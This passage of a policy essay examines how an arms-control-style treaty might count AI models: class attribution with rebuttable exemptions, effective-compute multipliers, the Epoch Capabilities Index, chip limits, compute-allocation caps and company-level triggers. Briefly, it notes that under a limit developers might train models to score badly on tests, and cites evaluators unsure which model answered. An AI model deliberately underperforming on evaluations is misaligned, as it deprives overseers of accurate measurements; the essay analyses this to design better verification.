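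If the largest model in a family fails a fair test, the smaller ones will usually fail too, and if a small model passes, the larger ones probably can as well. But a pass by the largest model is much weaker evidence about the smallest, which is a weakness in presuming that every member shares a capability. The parties could therefore make exemptions easier to obtain for smaller models than for larger ones.

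### Objections

Unlike a bomber with a curved fairing, a model's weights have no features that a satellite could photograph. A hash, a short code computed from a file, can show that two sets of weights are identical, but changing even one weight changes the code. To establish that one model was derived from another, inspectors would need training records or access to both models to compare their weights. They would also need to know which model a company was actually running.

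A secure area on a chip can certify which model produced an answer, and Ansari expects this to be ready for use within two to three years. Mathematical proofs that do the same without revealing the weights need perhaps five to ten years of research. None of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's review is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Identity checks could support a national law sooner than a treaty between rivals. In the meantime, placing the burden of proof on owners would help. A model whose origin its owner could not document would count as a member of the most restricted class it might plausibly belong to.

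Evaluators can be unsure which model they are testing even when nobody is cheating. When independent evaluators tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, its safeguards sometimes passed their questions to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one product the switch appeared only in a separate log, and that evaluators using the programming interface got a refusal unless they had chosen to retry with Opus. A test under the type rule would have to record which weights produced each answer, and evaluators would need access to a version without these safeguards.

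Classes can also overlap, because a developer can average the weights of two models or train one model on the outputs of five others. The simplest solution is to put such a model in every class it descends from and apply the strictest result, while counting it only once toward any limit on the number of models. But ordinary web pages now contain text written by AI, so if training on any amount of a model's output put a new model in its class, nearly every new model would soon qualify. The parties would need to set a minimum share of training data that comes from the class, or a minimum cost like the $5 million in New York's original rule on distillation.

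Developers might respond by avoiding tests that could make a whole class count. They have some commercial reason to test, since customers want to know what a model can do, but they can advertise its programming skill without checking whether it can attack a power grid. So the parties should not treat an untested model as harmless. They could require tests for any model above a certain amount of training compute, have outsiders run them, and count the model as capable until the results were in. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2025 when it treated gpt-5-thinking as High capability as a precaution, while saying it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI did this voluntarily, but a treaty would have to make it compulsory, and would still depend on inspectors to find models that developers kept secret.

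Over-counting small models is the hardest of these problems to avoid. SALT II counted about 150 Soviet missiles as MIRVed when they had no MIRVs, and counting AI models by broad class could lead to the same mistake with thousands of models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a small model given enough computation when it runs can sometimes outperform a larger one, so small size alone does not justify an exemption.

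One solution is a rebuttable presumption, which stands until the owner disproves it. Independent evaluators would give the small model the test its relative passed, with the same budget, and fine-tune it to look for hidden skills. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A large company can manage that, but a student who has fine-tuned a free model probably can't. One exemption should therefore cover every unmodified copy, and perhaps lightly modified ones too. It would end as soon as anyone got one of those models to pass the test.

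Exemptions would also help avoid the kind of incentive SALT II created to replace weaker missiles with stronger ones. If a weak model counted the same as a strong one and its developer could not prove the difference, the developer would gain nothing under the limit by keeping it weak.

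## Could a formula give each model a number that tracks its capability?

A test can establish that a class of models has a listed skill, but not how capable each model is overall. START met a similar need by giving every missile type an agreed number of warheads. AI negotiators could try to give each model an agreed number that tracks its capability better than raw training compute does. They could multiply training compute by a factor for each year of algorithmic progress, or by a factor for each technique that saves compute. They could also ignore compute and combine the model's scores on many tests.

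### A factor for each year

The simplest formula uses effective compute as the legal count, with a base year and a yearly factor that the parties agree on. With a factor of 2, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP three years after the base year counts as 7.2 × 10^25. With a factor of 4, it counts as 5.8 × 10^26, eight times as much. Published estimates of the true factor are much further apart than 2 and 4.

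For new models, this has the same effect as lowering the limit every year. An older model keeps the number it had when it was trained, so a lawful model does not become a violation as the rule tightens. But the parties would have to agree on how to date a model. If the date were the start of training, a developer could begin a small run in December, continue it for a year with newer methods and still get the old factor. Using the date of the most recent training would be safer.

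A yearly factor also assumes that everyone has equally good methods. It would give too high a count to a university using techniques from three years ago and, more dangerously, too low a count to a leading company with a secret advance.

### How companies used effective compute

AI companies have used effective compute for the more modest purpose of deciding when to test a model again. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a fourfold increase.

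Anthropic measured the increase in effective compute rather than assuming it from the time elapsed. A fourfold increase meant that the new model did as well on relevant tasks as the older one would have done with four times the training compute. A model below that level needed a full assessment only if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in months because it had no good way to measure their effect. It called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

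Anthropic had already struggled with an earlier version of the policy, which required a safety margin of six times the effective compute. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that it could not predict the margin with confidence using its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

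The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has the fourfold trigger. It commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, and to a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but gives no multiple for "significantly". Effective compute still appears in a footnote, which illustrates what doubling the rate of progress would mean. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at double the rate it would grow 81-fold. At the ninefold pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the old six-month rule would usually have applied before the fourfold trigger.

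For its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic tracked progress with an index of benchmark scores, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method. (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks.)

A vague measure does little harm when it only decides when to test, but developers would have much more reason to exploit the vagueness if the measure were used to enforce a limit. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company rewrote its policy partly because reaching a higher capability level would have triggered very costly precautions, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached that level. Any developer that calculates its own number under a limit would have the same incentive.

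### Multipliers for particular techniques

Pistillo and Villalobos instead adjust for the techniques a developer has used. They were trying to close loopholes in the American and European thresholds and did not have a treaty in mind. For two of the four techniques, they would lower the threshold instead of raising the model's count, which is arithmetically equivalent.

| Technique | Proposed adjustment | Main evidence |
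|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | A 2022 study of how language models improve with more training |
| Reusing an earlier model, for example by distillation | Lower the threshold about tenfold | Small language models and reinforcement-learning agents |
| Enlarging a trained model | Lower the threshold twofold to fivefold | Experiments that saved 20 to 76% of compute |
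| Extra computation in use | Treat 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount as 100 times the training compute | Repeated attempts at mathematics and programming problems |

The 15 percent figure comes from a statistical argument. In the 2022 Chinchilla study, a model's error in predicting text varied by about 1 percent by chance, so one could be confident that a 2 percent improvement was real. By the study's formula, a developer needs 14.4 percent more training compute to get that improvement, and Pistillo and Villalobos round this up to 15. Modifications that use less additional compute would not count, which exempts the many people who make small changes. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, whereas 15 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $15 million. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions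 of Meta's Llama models alone.

This threshold is for detecting improvement, not danger, and it comes from ordinary training on general text. Fine-tuning can be far more efficient. The paper cites UL2R, a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. Developers have also put much more computation into reinforcement learning since then, so post-training above 15 percent is no longer a sign that someone is disguising a new model as an old one. The recommendation was meant for the now revoked Executive Order 14110, since the European count already includes fine-tuning.

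The evidence that reuse cuts training compute tenfold is uneven. Microsoft's Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. MiniMA, distilled from a Llama model, used a fiftieth of its teacher's. But in a direct comparison of models trained with and without distillation, the best distilled models matched the others with 60 percent less compute, only a 2.5-fold reduction. Some of the other examples measure how much smaller the student is than its teacher, which doesn't show how much less compute it needed because a small model can train on more text. The remaining evidence comes from reinforcement-learning agents, including an experiment in which an agent with expert teachers matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps.

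Pistillo and Villalobos also offer a simpler rule for reuse, under which a student model is subject to the same requirements as its teacher whenever the teacher is above the threshold. This would cover a company that trains a very large model, never releases it and sells only a smaller model distilled from it. Regulators would not have to estimate the saving, but they would have to know about the unreleased teacher.

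To account for extra computation in use, the paper starts from the amount a model needs per token if its developer balanced its size and training data efficiently. This is about 10^11 FLOP for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Using 100 to 1,000 times as much is equivalent to multiplying the training compute by about 100, after which most abilities stop improving. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times as much is equivalent to multiplying it by 1,000 to 10,000. In the paper's example, a developer uses 10^15 FLOP per token instead of 10^11, so the model counts as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP and passes the European threshold. The paper describes that increase as three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and it is not obvious which conversion rate should apply.

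These rates come from experiments published between 2022 and 2024, mostly on models that made many separate attempts at a problem. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on hacking challenges were still rising at 50 million tokens. A single exchange rate is also doubtful in principle because, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, reasoning step by step brings sudden gains on some tasks where making the model larger had stopped helping. On those tasks, no amount of extra training of the older kind is equivalent to step-by-step reasoning.

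Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings, and ask for better ones. Their figures are useful evidence that each loophole is large, but are much less reliable as conversion rates.

The parties could instead count the computation that went into a model, without estimating savings. An appendix to the essay Keep the Future Human proposes tracing every digital computation that could have changed a model's output. The computation used to train a teacher model would then seem to count toward the student's total, with no need for a multiplier. But the total would also seem to include the work of any model that wrote some of the web pages in the training data, so the parties would need a cutoff.

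### One model, four counts

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model and 3 × 10^24 for post-training. Post-training used half as much computation as the original run, so it counts under the 15 percent rule. The developer also used an earlier model as a teacher, and customers can run the finished model with several hundred times the normal computation.

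| What the formula includes | Count (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | 6 × 10^24 | Below |
| Base training and post-training | 9 × 10^24 | Just below |
| The same, times 10 for reuse | 9 × 10^25 | 9 times above |
| The same, times 100 for computation in use | 9 × 10^27 | 900 times above |

The last figure is absurd for a model of this size, since it is many times the training compute of the largest runs of 2025. A yearly factor would inflate the count further. Three years after the base year, it would be 7.2 × 10^28 with a factor of 2 and 5.8 × 10^29 with a factor of 4.

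Multiplying the factors fails partly because they overlap. A developer can distil a model on worked solutions that a teacher model reached by reasoning at length, so the student already has some of the gain that the factor for computation in use is supposed to add. Estimates of yearly progress also include some of the gains from distillation and post-training, so a formula with all three factors counts those gains more than once.

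Savings also shrink when developers combine techniques, as Gundlach and colleagues found by testing several improvements together. The reuse factor is "up to" ten, so the formula may be multiplying the best case for one technique by an estimate from different models and tasks.

Any combined multiplier above 1.12 takes this model over the threshold, so the exact factors matter mainly for smaller models. With a combined multiplier of 1,000, every model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP would count as more than 10^25. That would include the hundreds of models that had passed 10^23 by the end of 2024.

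If the parties still wanted multipliers, they could apply only the largest one that fits, much as START took the higher of two figures for a new missile. The example would then count as 9 × 10^26. This method is still crude, but it avoids counting the same gain twice. It would be better to measure the techniques' combined effect by comparing the finished model with older models whose training compute is known.

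### As good as a large model of 2024

California's legislators considered a rule of this kind in the May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The draft needed no yearly factor because it compared performance directly. Fixing the comparison to 2024 also kept the standard from rising as models improved, much as SALT II compared new missiles with those flown by 1 May 1979.

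SALT II, however, referred to missiles that existed. When Pistillo and Villalobos checked at the end of 2024, no known model had passed 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to estimate the scores of a model that did not exist and then predict, before training, whether its own model would match them. Two honest developers could easily have disagreed. A workable version would name real models and require that copies be kept, so that evaluators could run old and new models on the same tests.

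### An index of test scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model with capability C should score

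1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so it gets half marks when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on the benchmark with the gentler slope, WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 percent on the steeper one, ARC-AGI. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results at once. This makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test.

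The index seems to measure something real. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with a measure built from a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, reports that the same method also predicts fairly well the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need.

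The score has several problems as a legal unit. Epoch AI explains that a model's score can shift slightly when new results arrive, even if nobody has changed or retested the model. Epoch AI may also revise the two fixed points on the scale. Under START, it would have been hard to accept a rule that changed the number of warheads attributed to one missile because someone had tested a different missile.

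The parties could freeze the set of benchmarks and each model's score. But as models approached full marks, a frozen index would gradually stop distinguishing between the strongest ones, which are the models a limit is meant to control.

One number also hides specialised skills. Epoch AI says that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A model that can design dangerous viruses but performs badly at everything else might easily fall below a capability threshold. The research paper found smaller differences of this kind between companies. Claude models scored higher on a programming benchmark, and lower on one that involved images, than their overall capability predicted, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. A template safety framework from METR avoids averaging by listing several benchmark scores. A model counts as below the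 threshold for general capability only if it stays below all of them.

A limit would also reverse the incentives that the index was designed to handle. Companies now want high scores, so Epoch AI guards against selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent results. Under a limit, companies near it would want low scores, and might choose weak settings or train a model to do badly on the tests. Settings can affect scores a lot, and the research paper gives scores for particular settings, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens for reasoning. The parties would have to specify a setting for every model.

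Small errors could decide whether a model was legal. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the research paper's original scale, while the leading models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. The gap between first and tenth was less than five months of progress. Governments might also object to an index owned by a private organisation. Epoch AI owns the ECI and runs it independently, but Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the underlying research and helped write the paper.

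An index is therefore more useful for deciding which models need a closer look than for setting a legal limit. People can disagree about a new model's exact score and still see that it is far ahead of the last one tested.

### What happened to formulas for computers

The United States has used performance formulas in its export controls on computers for decades. In the 1990s the Commerce Department used composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula adjusted for the length of the numbers a processor handled, so a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of a 64-bit one. It then combined the ratings of a machine's processors into one figure, which manufacturers could calculate from the design before selling the machine.

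Ordinary computers soon became as fast as the controlled ones. In 1996 exporters needed a licence to sell computers rated above 7,000 to civilian customers in countries such as China and Russia, or above 2,000 to military customers there. By 2002 the government had raised the level to 190,000. A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase to Congress and then wait, at first for 180 days, while chips kept improving.

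In 2006 the department replaced the formula as well as the number. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more and weights them by processor type. Vector processors, which specialised supercomputers used for operating on long lists of numbers at once, get a weight of 0.9, and other processors get 0.3. A machine that performs ten trillion such operations per second is therefore rated at nine trillion if it uses vector processors and three trillion if it doesn't. This is attribution by type, and the regulations specify how many vector units and registers a chip must have to get the higher weight.

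These formulas lasted because they described hardware. A processor's peak speed is part of its design, and an engineer from either country can calculate it. The formulas did not measure what a customer could achieve with better software, which an AI formula would have to capture. Even so, the Commerce Department had to change the number repeatedly and eventually had to change the formula.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) finds a political weakness in more recent controls. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips based on their processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. In January 2025 it added a framework that also covered the weights of models trained with large amounts of compute. Within four months the Commerce Department said it would withdraw that framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December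 2025 the government approved sales of powerful H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

Gupta and Reddie argue that such reversals were easy because nobody had defined the harm the numbers were supposed to prevent. They would define the weaponisation of AI by its effects and set the thresholds using regularly updated tests. They point out that Ukraine's armed forces use small models on chips about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200, so a limit on computing performance can miss systems that matter in war.

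A clear purpose would make it easier to debate whether a number is still right. A government could still abandon the number, because an administration can withdraw a benchmark threshold just as it can withdraw a compute threshold. A treaty makes withdrawal harder, but it also makes a mistaken formula harder to correct.

### Who changes the formula?

Any formula for AI will need updating, and the parties could handle this in three ways.

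The governments could agree on a fixed schedule, such as a factor of 3 every year. Developers could then plan training runs in advance, and the governments would not have to negotiate each change. But any error in the factor compounds each year. If one side believes the true factor is 2 and the other believes it is 4, their counts differ twofold after one year and 32-fold after five. A schedule is therefore safest when it covers a short period.

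Automatic updates would be based on evidence instead of a forecast. For example, evaluators could keep a set of older models and look each year for new ones that match them with less training compute. If the new models typically needed a quarter of the compute, the factor for that year would be 4. Evaluators should use the median of many comparisons, because one unusually efficient model can distort the result. But the method depends on developers disclosing their compute, and a developer that had found a much better algorithm would have a reason to hide it, since disclosure would raise everyone's count.

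A commission could consider evidence that the writers of a formula did not foresee. The European Commission has this kind of power over the 10^25 threshold and can use it without the consent of the companies it regulates, but a commission of rival governments needs both sides to agree. The Standing Consultative Commission could not choose between American and Soviet figures for the SS-25's predecessor, and choosing between two estimates of algorithmic progress would be no easier.

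The default that applies when the commission cannot agree may therefore matter more than the commission's formal powers. If the factor stays the same until both sides approve a change, better algorithms loosen the limit every month, and a government that benefits from this only has to stall. If the factor rises on a modest schedule unless both sides agree otherwise, the government that wants a looser count has to bring evidence that progress has been slower. The schedule could also rise too fast, and the limit would then forbid models weaker than the ones the parties meant to stop. But the developers of those models would have a good reason to publish their compute figures, which the commission would need in order to correct the schedule.

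## Would it be better to count chips, workloads or companies?

Any rule that counts AI models has to define where one model ends and the next begins, and which earlier training counts toward each. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list some of the harder cases. When a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, officials must decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning from its users, all the computation used to run it might count as training. If a model above a threshold discovers a better design, officials would have to decide whether to treat a small model built to that design as above the threshold too.

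Legislators could answer each question, but they would have to write detailed answers while the methods keep changing. They could avoid many of these questions by counting chips, the work those chips do, or the companies that develop the models.

### Chips

Chips are physical objects, and a few companies own most of the computing power used for advanced AI. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors could measure this power by operations per second, memory or the connections between devices. These measures can rank two chips differently, so a limit on chips needs a conversion rule.

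*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty draft discussed earlier, converts every chip into H100-equivalents. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the drafters multiply 989 by 16 to get a score of 15,824. A chip that performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers gets the same score, so manufacturers cannot change a chip's rating by quoting its speed on shorter numbers.

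A limit of 100 chips that didn't adjust for speed would have the same weakness as the 1972 limit on launchers, because an owner could replace 100 old chips with 100 faster ones and stay within it. In H100-equivalents, a chip four times as fast as an H100 counts as four, much as a missile with four warheads counted as four under New START.

The draft applies this unit to clusters. Any group of chips with more speed or more memory than sixteen H100s must be in a monitored facility. Suppose a new chip has half an H100's speed and twice its memory, or 160 gigabytes. Nine of them have the speed of only 4.5 H100s, but their combined 1,440 gigabytes is above the limit of 1,280, so the rule covers them. The rule also covers three ordinary servers with eight H100s each if they are in the same building.

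The draft treaty counts doubtful cases against the owner. It counts broken chips as working until its technical body certifies their destruction, much as START counted empty silos until their owner eliminated them. The drafters also found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they would monitor any cluster above the limit that its owner could configure for AI.

The number sixteen comes from the treaty's training limits. Sixteen H100s can reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Few people would wait two years for a prohibited model, so limiting unmonitored chips also limits unmonitored training.

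Better algorithms weaken this protection, because the conversion rule accounts for faster hardware but not for better software. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after three years sixteen H100s can do in 27 days what now takes them two years. To keep the wait at two years, the parties would have to lower the limit from sixteen H100s to about 0.6 of one, and monitor individual chips. The drafters already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

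A count of chips also reveals little about how they are used. The revoked federal order required reports on clusters with fast connections and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, according to Ansari. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A cluster of that size can answer customers' questions one month and train a new model the next, with no change in the count.

The treaty's drafters therefore do not rely on chip counts alone. Inspectors would check what the chips in monitored facilities were running, and the treaty's governing council could limit how many new chips factories make each year. This limit would slow a country that left the treaty and raced to build a prohibited model, because the country would have fewer chips. But its chips would still become more useful as algorithms improved.

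### Workloads

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that analysed Amodei's waiting period, proposes counting the work a company's chips do. The first part of its plan, described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), is "verified compute allocation disclosures". A company would log every job on its chips, including how long it ran, who started it and what data it used. It would then convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the share that went to each. An independent auditor would check the result.

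In the second part of the plan, the company moves computing time away from capabilities research, the work that makes AI more capable. The table shows a hypothetical company before and after this change.

| Use of computing time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results later feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
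| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row covers the computation used to answer customers when those answers later become training data. A limit on training can easily miss this computation. Larsen and Dean count it as capabilities research, so the company's capabilities share falls from 66 to 20 percent.

Counting research computing also covers the experiments in which researchers discover better algorithms. A limit on training runs does not restrict most of these experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying only training runs would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep improving their methods, and capabilities could jump once the next run was allowed. A cap on research computing directly slows the improvement in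 methods, which neither a chip limit nor a training limit does.

### What a 15 percent cap might achieve

Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing time from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They use the term to mean a rapid acceleration of progress once AI does the research. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They published the plan in mid-November 2026, which left companies about six weeks to set up the logging and audits. They think a year's delay would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

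A simple formula gives a sense of whether a year is plausible. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where the labour can come from people or AI. If the company in the table cut its capabilities share from 66 to 15 percent, it would keep 23 percent of its research compute. With the same labour, its software progress would fall to about 51 percent of the old speed, because 0.23 to the power 0.45 is about 0.51. Work that would have taken one year would take two. A delay of a year is therefore reasonable if the explosion would otherwise be about a year away.

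*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a similar relationship, in which a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival does research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. The slowdown could be larger than these figures imply, because AI systems that do research also run on chips, and the cap covers the computation they use. If labour also fell to 23 percent, so would the speed of progress.

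Better AI would weaken the cap in a different way than it would weaken a training limit. The cap counts hours of computing, and each hour can produce more as the models doing the research improve. In Tadepalli's formula, if research labour became 3.4 times as productive, the company would return to its old speed without using any more chips.

The compute allowed under a percentage cap also grows with the company. If its stock of chips triples every year, then after about 16 months, 15 percent of the stock will equal the amount it used for research before the cap. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends a hard cap on the total compute that a company uses for research. That would stop the growth, but it would depend more on the conversion rates between types of chips. A mistaken rate changes the total, but it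 doesn't affect the percentages if the company uses the same mix of chips for everything.

Another option is to restrict which models can do the research. A company might be limited to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates a compute cap as about as good as such a delay, or slightly better. It recommends both if politics allows, because the cap works immediately and the delay has more lasting benefits. The delay would bring back the problem of deciding when a model finished training.

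### How accurate would the count be?

Dean and Larsen write on the proposal's website that basic logging and auditing is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were under strong pressure to misreport. This figure is a projection for a system they have designed on paper, not a measurement from audits of AI companies.

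If the 6 percent is a share of all the company's computing, a company that reports 15 percent might be using 21 percent. That is 40 percent more research compute than the cap allows, although by Tadepalli's formula it would speed up software progress by only about 16 percent. An error of that size is tolerable in a rule meant to slow research, but far too large for a complete ban, because a company that reported no capabilities research could still be doing a great deal.

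Dean and Larsen would also have companies publish descriptions of a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, that they had classified as something other than capabilities research. Projects that used more computing would be more likely to be chosen. If 10 percent of the computing in this group were misclassified capabilities research, and each choice were independent, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one misclassified project. At 1 percent, the chance would be about 26 percent. As with New START's inspections, a sample is much more likely to reveal large errors than small ones. Unlike New START's inspectors, who could count re-entry vehicles, readers of these descriptions would have to judge what each project was for.

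### Where capabilities research begins

The cap depends on a boundary between capabilities research and everything else, which is itself a counting rule. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes AI safer. The main examples are training stronger models, producing or filtering training data, and running experiments to improve algorithms. Running existing models to help with this work also counts.

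Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters little as long as work outside the cap cannot do much to advance capabilities. That is a sensible test for a limit because it tolerates harmless errors, but it still requires somebody to predict what a piece of research will lead to. A missile's flight test showed how many re-entry vehicles it could release, but a company that reports every two weeks, as Larsen and Dean suggest, would have to classify many experiments before anyone knew the results.

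Measurements from the chips would do little to help an auditor distinguish safety experiments from capabilities experiments. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training among other kinds of computing with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates. But safety and capabilities experiments can both involve training a model and may use the hardware in the same way, so an auditor needs to understand the research to tell them apart.

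Counting mixed projects in full also affects which projects researchers choose. Suppose one project would make a model both more honest and more useful, while another would only make it more useful. If both need the same amount of computing, they use the same amount of the cap, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to choose the more profitable one. SALT II's type rule created a similar incentive. Counting only part of a mixed project would reduce this problem, but companies and auditors would then argue about how much to count.

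An earlier version of the plan, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), avoids this boundary. It suggests minimum shares, such as 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would check that the company published all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide whether the research was really about safety. A company that used this share to improve its models would give its discoveries to its competitors.

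Counting research by whether it is published works better than counting it by purpose, because publication is easier to check. But published research can still advance capabilities, and everyone could then use it. Some safety work is also dangerous to publish, so the rule would need exceptions, which would have to be defined. Lifland and colleagues would therefore measure what the models can do, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast.

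*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare ways of dividing a laboratory's computing. Among the rules Gan tested, fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless safety research also advances capabilities. The result therefore depends most on the boundary between safety and capabilities research, which is also the hardest to draw. In the same model, a laboratory can take computing for extra safety research from what it uses to serve customers, without delaying any capability. A minimum share for safety will therefore not necessarily slow AI down unless capabilities research also has a maximum share.

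The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, would have officials specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies would have incentives to move resources into other work only after research passed a threshold. This would avoid slowing harmless research, but officials would have to define dangerous research as well as capabilities research.

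Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, notes that limits on computing are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more of its computing from research to serving customers. Leicht still considers limits on computing fairly easy to game, and would follow them with safety standards and direct limits on the speed of progress. Computing hours are easy to measure, but deciding which hours count takes judgement, and new research methods would keep producing cases that the original definition did not cover.

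### Companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large AI developers, whatever models they build. They compare this with American financial regulation, where many of a bank's duties depend on features of the bank, such as its size. They think AI development is more like banking than like making medicines. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines change more slowly, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

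Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and the law could instead count only spending on computing. They expect a trigger like this to need fewer updates than a limit on training compute, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

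OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, is good evidence for the argument. It was much smaller than o1 but beat many leading models at programming and mathematics, and it almost certainly fell below the training threshold in California's SB 1047. A rule based on OpenAI's spending would have covered the company's work on o1-mini, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

A rule for companies can also cover risks that no single model creates, which counting each model's training compute would miss. For example, a developer might fail to protect a powerful secret algorithm, or combine dozens of small models into a system as dangerous as one large model.

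Under this approach, a company would report at regular intervals on new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially. These duties would be the same whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new system built from old parts. They would therefore not depend on the kind of question disputed in the SS-25 and RS-24 cases, which was whether a missile was a new type.

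The company would still have to decide which gains are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring capabilities and risks would remain difficult, but they do not want the law's coverage to depend on those measurements. Relying on the company's judgement works well for reporting, because a company in doubt can file a report. It would work less well for a limit, because the same judgement would determine whether the company had broken the law. A size test determines which companies have duties, but a limit would still need something to count within each company.

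One objection is that a developer could split itself into several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, for example under banking law's tests for common control. They expect attempts at evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. Their reply is persuasive for a deliberate split, but less so for ordinary partnerships in which one company supplies the chips, another trains the model and a third adapts it.

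The spending trigger also raises accounting problems, because officials would have to decide how much of a researcher's salary or a data centre's cost belongs to advanced AI. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that ambiguities in such calculations can create loopholes. But auditors are used to checking spending, and companies have less room to argue about whether they spent $3 billion or $1 billion than about whether a model is new.

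Small developers are a harder problem. A high trigger spares start-ups the paperwork and lets regulators concentrate on five to ten American companies, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate. But it leaves out a small company with a dangerous model. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls 3.9-fold a year, as estimated earlier, a capability that costs $1 billion to reach today would cost about $17 million in three years, far below the trigger.

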